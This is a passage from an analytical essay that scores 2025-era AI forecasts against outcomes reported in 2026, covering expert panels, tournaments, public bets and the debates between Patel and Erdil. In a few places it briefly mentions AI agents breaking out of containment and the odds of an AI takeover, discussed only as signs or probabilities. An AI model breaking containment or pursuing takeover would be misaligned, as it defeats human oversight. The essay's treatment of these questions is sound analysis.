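The joint essay ended with its authors promising to keep working together on metrics to show which future was coming. For now, each side is measuring what matters most in its own account. The closest thing to the promised work so far is CRUX, the project behind the iPhone app and the shadow evaluations, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team co-wrote either paper. That team has meanwhile improved its own model, which now estimates how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies.

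Shadow evaluations could help both. Kirgis and colleagues designed them partly to test an assumption behind many forecasts of self-improvement, that researchers will hand whole projects to AI and get useful results back. A superhuman AI researcher should pass such a test easily. If the best agents were still failing it at the end of 2027, the *AI 2027* team's latest forecast would almost certainly be wrong. If the agents passed, Narayanan and Kapoor would have lost the argument about the first bottleneck but could still be right about the second.

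## Forecasts made in 2025 and scored in 2026

Narayanan also helped write the paper behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a much larger test of AI forecasts. The panel has made dated predictions since June 2025, and the outcomes of some are now known. An older tournament has also produced its first scores, so researchers can check whether people who were right about AI in the short run share a view about catastrophe.

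### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the eight-week project in 2023, sends out five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. It pays experts $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy. In the first three rounds, or waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

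Each question has resolution criteria, and many rely on outside data. For example, one question is about AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems so hard that a PhD student might need several days to solve one. The institute uses scores reported by the research group Epoch AI. If Epoch changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the original ones. If a model was trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or reject its score.

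The panel itself settles other questions. For one of them, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and forecast what percentage of the panel will choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25% if they expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think rapid progress is.

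The experts who agreed to join differed somewhat from the full group the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Some 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, the main results hardly changed.

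### Five forecasts and their outcomes

The table compares five forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, collected many of these results in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
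| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the worst of these. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score about four years before then. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists but forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

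The programming result looks more dramatic than it was, because the test contained only 15 problems. According to a note below the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the four best models had each solved one problem when the institute asked the question, and three different problems between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%), which was five times the previous best score but only two more problems than the earlier models had solved between them. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, but the test's problems change over time, so the two figures may not refer to the same set.

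Forecasts can depend heavily on the information supplied with the question, as the figures for AI-assisted work show. LEAP told panellists that generative AI had assisted with 2% of American work hours in November 2024. A later version of the study behind that figure replaced it with a range whose midpoint was 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were predicting that AI use would double. If the later estimate is right, it grew by about 40%, so they underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth.

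An outdated starting figure also contributed to low revenue forecasts in a separate AI Digest survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey's 421 participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But they had mainly underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only about $19 billion. *AI 2027* also underestimated growth, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

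### How far the panel changed its mind

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans.

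The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level, from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by 0.07. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

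These are small changes for people who had just seen AI beat many of their forecasts, and a substantial minority moved in the opposite direction. Panellists may not have regarded test scores as good evidence about society. Someone who thinks adoption is the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can be wrong about FrontierMath by four years and still have little reason to change a forecast about 2040. The survey also came before most of the year's results in mathematics.

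The superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did, and on one question they had come to expect faster progress. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. The experts and superforecasters both still expected a long wait for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

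METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before this survey closed, so the median forecasts for the end of December had almost come true while people were still submitting forecasts.

### When AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems as the most important in mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups of forecasters had estimated when AI would solve, or help solve, another.

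| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus | Median date of December 2035 |

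In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd called the 7% forecast "woefully off" and said that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The groups in the table were not necessarily equally wrong, because their questions differed. The researchers were thinking of a problem *like* a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP also counted substantial help from AI, if a panel of five mathematicians agreed that the AI's contribution was original and important and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. A quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another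 quarter put it at 30% or less.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. When Mayland read the rules, he realised that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 for the question to resolve yes by the end of 2027, and he cut his forecast to almost nothing.

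OpenAI's solution therefore came more than a year before LEAP's 2027 deadline but too late to count. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1, no as 0 and low scores best. If the question resolves as no, Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004, while a forecaster who foresaw OpenAI's result but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 90% will score 0.81. Todd's 7%, if it was an answer to this question, will score 0.005. That would be a very good score, even though the forecast was badly wrong about AI, because the question depends on what the Clay Mathematics Institute does by the deadline.

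The 2030 version is still open. The institute could recognise OpenAI's solution in September 2028 at the earliest, but it took seven years to recognise a solution to the Poincaré conjecture. The experts' median forecast of 20% is also hard to interpret, because panellists who had read the rules were estimating the chance that a solution would appear by about the end of 2028, while those who hadn't were probably estimating the chance of one by the end of 2030. Mayland said that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and suspected that the rules had lowered the panel's forecasts.

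Mayland took into account that the problems were about a century old on average and that only one of the seven had been solved. But he worried that this history would be a poor guide, because AI might find easy what people find hard. He was influenced most by a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Press reports later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, and the reports were right about the problem, although a different company solved it. Mayland thought other panellists might have missed the remark. They might also have dismissed it as salesmanship, which would have been reasonable given other executives' records.

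### Todd's scorecard

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd wrote, what leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

The scorecard also records Todd's own mistakes. In March 2025 Todd had argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused the article of repeating company hype. Of the article's rough predictions for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. On the LEAP panel, three of Todd's forecasts fell within the range Todd had given, and the two that missed were much too low.

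Todd gives two main explanations. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is comparable to going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but *AI 2027* did too, so the result doesn't favour one over the other. It was also easy to predict without knowing anything about AI, because economies rarely change much in 18 months.

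Todd published the scorecard in October, more than two months before the deadline for the end-of-2026 forecasts, which skews the count toward underestimates. Revenue and the best test scores mostly go up, so a forecast that is too low can fail at any time, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it couldn't yet be counted as a miss in October.

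The choice of forecasts matters even more. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, grades the public predictions the site considers loudest, and its results look like the opposite of Todd's. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and four were overestimates. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The oldest, from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, was that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

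Both lists can be accurate. Bold predictions attract attention and usually fail, while the median of a large panel tends to be cautious. A sceptic who remembers Musk's promises and a concerned person who remembers the panel's medians will disagree about whether AI has been overhyped. Todd acknowledged that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little" understates how far off Musk's prediction was.

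Todd's claim about "almost everyone" also leaves out the AI Digest's participants, who mostly predicted test scores well. Around the start of 2025 they forecast a year-end FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering problems, and too high on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where they forecast 88% and the best score was 80.9%. Their largest error on a test was on a set of hacking tasks, where they forecast 62% and AI reached 82%.

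The forecasters were less accurate about things outside the tests. They underestimated revenue, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch's article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI becomes impressive at the rate optimists about progress expect but useful at the rate doubters expect. Revenue grew faster than either group had forecast, which counts against the second half of his view.

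### The 2022 tournament

Scores from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cover a longer period. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

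| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, although the experts look clearly better here. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

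The climate technology forecasts help explain how the experts could lose their advantage. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own subjects, as well as from knowledge of AI.

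Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

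### Short-term accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. If the most accurate forecasters had all given AI a high chance of causing extinction, or a low one, that would have been some evidence about the danger.

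The AI Digest survey had a similar result. Half of its participants expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. As a group they predicted test scores well, but this gives little support to their fears, because participants who expected these machines by 2030 were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate, than those who expected them later.

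Neither result proves that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk. The tournament's 38 questions covered several subjects, and a score on so few questions depends partly on luck, which could hide a real relationship. The institute describes the evidence as limited so far. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that such contests are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Good average accuracy doesn't remove the problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

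A weak relationship would be unsurprising, because forecasting FrontierMath results correctly is no evidence of good judgement about whether people could control a superhuman system.

The missed forecasts should still matter to some sceptics. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of strong AGI by 2040 from 5% to 30% because of the 2026 results, the chance they give to catastrophe should rise sixfold, unless they also come to think strong AGI is less dangerous. The results matter much less to a sceptic who already expected strong AGI but doubts it would do much harm. Most superforecasters in the 2023 project were closer to that position, since they already expected powerful AI by 2100.

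Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk have been influential partly because of their good forecasting record, but their record on AI is now poor. This is a good reason to stop deferring to them on AI, but not to adopt the concerned camp's estimates instead, because nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

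## Thresholds and bets named in advance, and what people did when they were met

Scoring a forecast shows who was wrong, but not what should change as a result. Some people have said in advance what would change their minds about AI, so we can compare their later reactions with what they said.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls how he and other sceptical computer scientists talked about AI taking over the world twenty years ago. They found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. If it ever happened, they said, there would be signs first. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals. AI would also solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Prize problem, and that would be the time to panic.

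Aaronson wrote this a week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, and he thinks the signs have now appeared. He complains of a "shell game" in which people insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing, though they had doubted it themselves, and then say they'll take notice only when it does something else. He suggests imagining how the past few weeks' news would have looked twenty years ago. If it would have looked like the start of runaway AI progress, he thinks people should accept that it is, and not change their standard now.

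He is describing a general attitude from memory, without names or dates, so it is hard to hold anyone to it. Some sceptics who wrote down their expected reactions had predicted a much smaller change in their views. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic expected an AI solution to a famous open problem to make almost no difference to their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. These sceptics aren't moving a threshold if they stay calm now.

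Sceptics who relied on the absence of signs have lost that reason for calm, but seeing signs doesn't prove that a takeover is coming, even if signs would precede any takeover. How much a sceptic's estimate should rise depends on how likely the signs were to appear anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gave takeover a 1% chance and was sure the signs would come before it. If the sceptic thought the signs had only a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, seeing them should raise the 1% to about 9%. If they had a 50% chance of appearing otherwise, it should rise only to about 2%.

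### When moving a threshold is fair

A threshold is partly a guess about what a task requires. Someone who planned to panic when an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem was probably assuming that only a broad, humanlike intelligence could solve one. If a system solves one but can't do most office jobs, the task required less general ability than that person assumed, and it would be odd for them to panic just because they had planned to.

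In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel defended moving the goalposts, though he accepted that complaints about it are often fair. He also measured progress by AI companies' revenue, which doesn't depend on any test. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argued that companies would spend trillions on AI that could really do their work. He said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that, though their actual revenue at the time suggests about three. That revenue had more than tripled by July 2026, which has begun to count against him.

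To tell a fair change from an evasion, it helps to ask whether the person gave the reason before the result, and whether the reason predicts anything new. The second question matters more, because a reason thought of afterwards may still be right, as long as it can be tested.

For example, a sceptic might say that AI succeeded at mathematics because computers can check proofs. This is a good explanation because Patel and others were already discussing the importance of checkable answers in 2025, and because it predicts that AI will lag on work that nobody can check automatically. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) describes a worse reply. People who are pressed to say what AI can't do end up saying that it can't dream, love or laugh, which doesn't matter to a finance team doing its accounts and doesn't predict whether AI can do them.

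theahura also thinks the burden of proof now falls on anyone who says there is some human task AI can't do. After so many failed limits, this is reasonable. But the lack of a known limit doesn't supply a date, and someone can accept the argument and still expect the last tasks to take 50 years.

### Dates that passed

People who are worried about AI should also be held to their predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns about superintelligence, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger cites. The site graded what Hinton's advice implied about jobs, not whether the software read scans better. A defender could say that Hinton was right about the software and wrong about the jobs,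 but that would concede that a technical ability doesn't automatically have the consequences people expect, and many warnings about AI assume that it will.

Elon Musk, who backed the 2023 call for a pause, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses him of quietly pushing back the date. The new claim differs a little, since it covers only digital work, but Musk's post gave no reason for the earlier miss. Marcus had offered to bet $1 million against the first prediction, and in his *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor offers to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus says Musk never responded to either offer.

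The *AI 2027* team also moved its dates. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", in a story included in the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* Unlike Musk, the team published its model, its reasons and new dates that can be proved wrong. But it has changed its dates often enough that nobody should rely heavily on any one of them.

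People who expect rapid progress can also set a threshold that turns out to mean less than they thought. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suggested that once AI could beat people at mathematics, it would have nothing fundamental left to master. AI has since won the medal and solved a Millennium Prize problem, but it still can't do many ordinary jobs. The other party to the bet had asked how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

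Warnings of extinction are harder to check this way. Many have no date, and most of the others concern future years. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence against them, but people who give no date also can't claim credit for being right so far.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who both worried about AI catastrophe, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They settled on the question of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as 16%.

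Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also set out roughly how a gold medal would change his other forecasts:

| Forecast | Before | After a gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the world by 2040 | 25% | 40% |
| AI's final advance is very sudden (a "hard takeoff") | 30% | 50% |

He also said that a gold medal would reveal little about the nature of intelligence or about whether progress is smooth, because the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. A silver or bronze medal, he said, would not change his forecasts at all.

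Yudkowsky would also earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability and each bit represents a doubling. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first suggested that observers should adjust the weight they gave each man accordingly, then backed away when a commenter objected that neither had spent much time on the question.

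In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved as yes, with Christiano confirming the result. Writing the terms down had worked, since he did not argue that the medal didn't count. The result did little to vindicate Yudkowsky, who had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and a commenter who had put the chance at 30% did better than either of them.

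Epoch AI concluded much less from the medals. Before the contest, its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had separated informative results from those that would only generate hype, and pointed out that one of Google's specialised systems had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Epoch had explained how it would judge the results before it knew them, which makes this conclusion less likely to be an excuse.

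Christiano and Epoch can both be right, because they started from different dates. A gold medal was surprising from the viewpoint of 2021 but much less so by July 2025, after AI had reached the silver standard. Christiano's plan also has a flaw, because people who change their forecasts only when a threshold is met will ignore evidence that arrives before then. If silver makes gold next year more likely, and gold would raise a person's forecast for 2040, then silver should raise it too.

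Christiano has since become far more worried about the near future than he had planned to be. In November 2026 he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Too much else has happened since the Olympiad to attribute the change to it. The new forecast will be hard to use against him. If a year passes without superintelligence, a sceptic who had given it a 2% chance will outscore him by only about half a bit. If companies slow down, the forecast can't be scored because its condition won't have been met.

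Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for bets that tested more of their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought several things were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a world economy that doubled within four years before any catastrophe. But a person who expects the world to end soon afterwards can't collect much on that bet. Like the rival authors at the 2025 workshop, they struggled to find a large disagreement that would resolve in time to be useful.

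### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test in December 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of them by then.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write an accurate obituary or short biography; learn almost any new video game within hours |
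| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The very best people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Even if AI manages everything in the first two rows, Brundage needs two tasks from the last row to win. He accepted ten-to-one odds, risking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so in an ordinary bet he would need to be more than 91% confident of winning to expect a profit. The odds are weaker evidence of his confidence here because both men will donate their money whatever happens, and the winner only chooses where the loser's donation goes. An early Metaculus forecast for *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

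The bet has some good protections against later excuses. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks can't be split among ten entirely separate systems, and a panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, even if no company has tried it. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they clarified the proof task, which now requires an AI to translate 20 papers from different areas without failure.

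On 2 September 2026, Marcus thought AI had still solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges haven't ruled. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came six days later, and its model had checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That is one long proof rather than 20 papers, but it makes a count of zero for that task harder to defend.

Marcus was less careful with another forecast. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, described a view common in San Francisco that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one or two years, according to a summary of the podcast *Moonshots EP 183* (2025). He also expected AI "savants" in every field within five years (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*). Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics,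 and notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus was badly wrong if he meant the mathematics, because the Navier–Stokes solution came 14 months after Schmidt spoke. If he meant savants in every field, nobody can tell until 2030 whether he was wrong. Todd quotes only those two words, which are much less useful than the bet because they include no probability or reason.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of further mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI hadn't revealed how it produced the proofs or how often it had failed, information that would help distinguish the two possibilities.

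Marcus had been asking for generality since at least 2024, and only one of the ten tasks is specifically about mathematics, so this isn't the shell game, though it may look like it. His doubt also implies a prediction that if the system's skill is confined to checkable problems, it shouldn't bring AI much closer to writing good books or legal briefs. So he passes the test on this point, even if he fails it on Schmidt's forecast.

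In *Two dire warnings* (2026), Marcus called a former Anthropic employee's warning about leading AI companies plausible, but thought the employee exaggerated what AI would do soon and said too little about current harms.

### Patel changes the linking premise

In June 2025 Patel called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do, a "huge bottleneck" for AI. In a December 2025 essay, he described companies training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if AI was close to learning like a person.

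By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

Mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves models. Trying thousands of ideas and combining known ones may be enough. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher,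 thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

Patel also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI coding help the most went from about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the researchers used, not how much they achieved with it.

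His view of present systems changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. A reader who used AI every day at work had seen nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job where he used it every day too. Patel was claiming that AI which is good at one narrow thing, AI research, could produce successors that are good at everything, not that GPT-6 could do the reader's job. In 2025 he had treated poor learning as a barrier to general AI, and he now expects automated research to remove that barrier.

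Patel therefore changed his mind before AI overcame the bottleneck he had named. His change of mind deserves the same scrutiny as a sceptic's new excuse. He does make risky predictions in his new argument, though, including that AI will soon make as much progress in one year as it made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The weak point in Patel's argument is whether AI research is enough like mathematics. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, argued that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work, because a model can learn to raise a score without becoming more capable. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that better learning methods tend to help on many tasks at once. He also helped run a study of progress in models' initial training since 2019, which found that better data contributed more than better designs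 did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating more, and AI researchers don't need expertise in other fields to do either. That supports Patel's argument where data is concerned, but agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment still did poorly when they had to design open-ended research themselves.

### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is advancing quickly but still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", so his forecast has probably moved closer too, although AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone.

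Erdil mainly doubts that recursive self-improvement could teach AI to use a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that a decade of progress took six months. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil argues that even good automated researchers may soon run short of chips or data, which they can't replace with cleverness, so his doubt doesn't depend on present systems being bad at research.

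Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities aren't very far apart, and that either one is high enough to require a serious plan. Suppose their forecasts for AI better than any human expert arriving before 2029 are 50% and 20%, respectively. If it arrives by then, the odds on Kokotajlo's view relative to Erdil's should rise by a factor of about 2.5. If it doesn't, the odds should move towards Erdil's view by a factor of 1.6. Neither result would settle the argument.

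They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Even Kokotajlo could accept that claim about present systems. Applying it to future systems requires assuming that AIs will stay nice as they become much more powerful, and forecasts of when AI will arrive can't test that assumption.

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI-controlled robots will do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, and that AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam. Marcus and Brundage's list also includes video games, and Patel suggests them as a measure of general ability, but Marcus and Patel care about how quickly the AI learns. An AI that beat every game on Steam after millions of practice rounds would fulfil Erdil's prediction but fail Marcus's task.

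## How to write a forecast that both sides can check

Suppose one person says "AI cannot do real research" and another answers "it soon will". They could repeat this for years because neither has named a task or a date.

### From a slogan to a question

Both sides first need to agree on which systems and which task they mean, because AI's research results vary so much that a claim like "AI cannot do real research" can be wrong in one case and right in another. In October 2026, OpenAI released results from its model's work on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Yet the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations wrote machine-learning papers that earned clear rejections.

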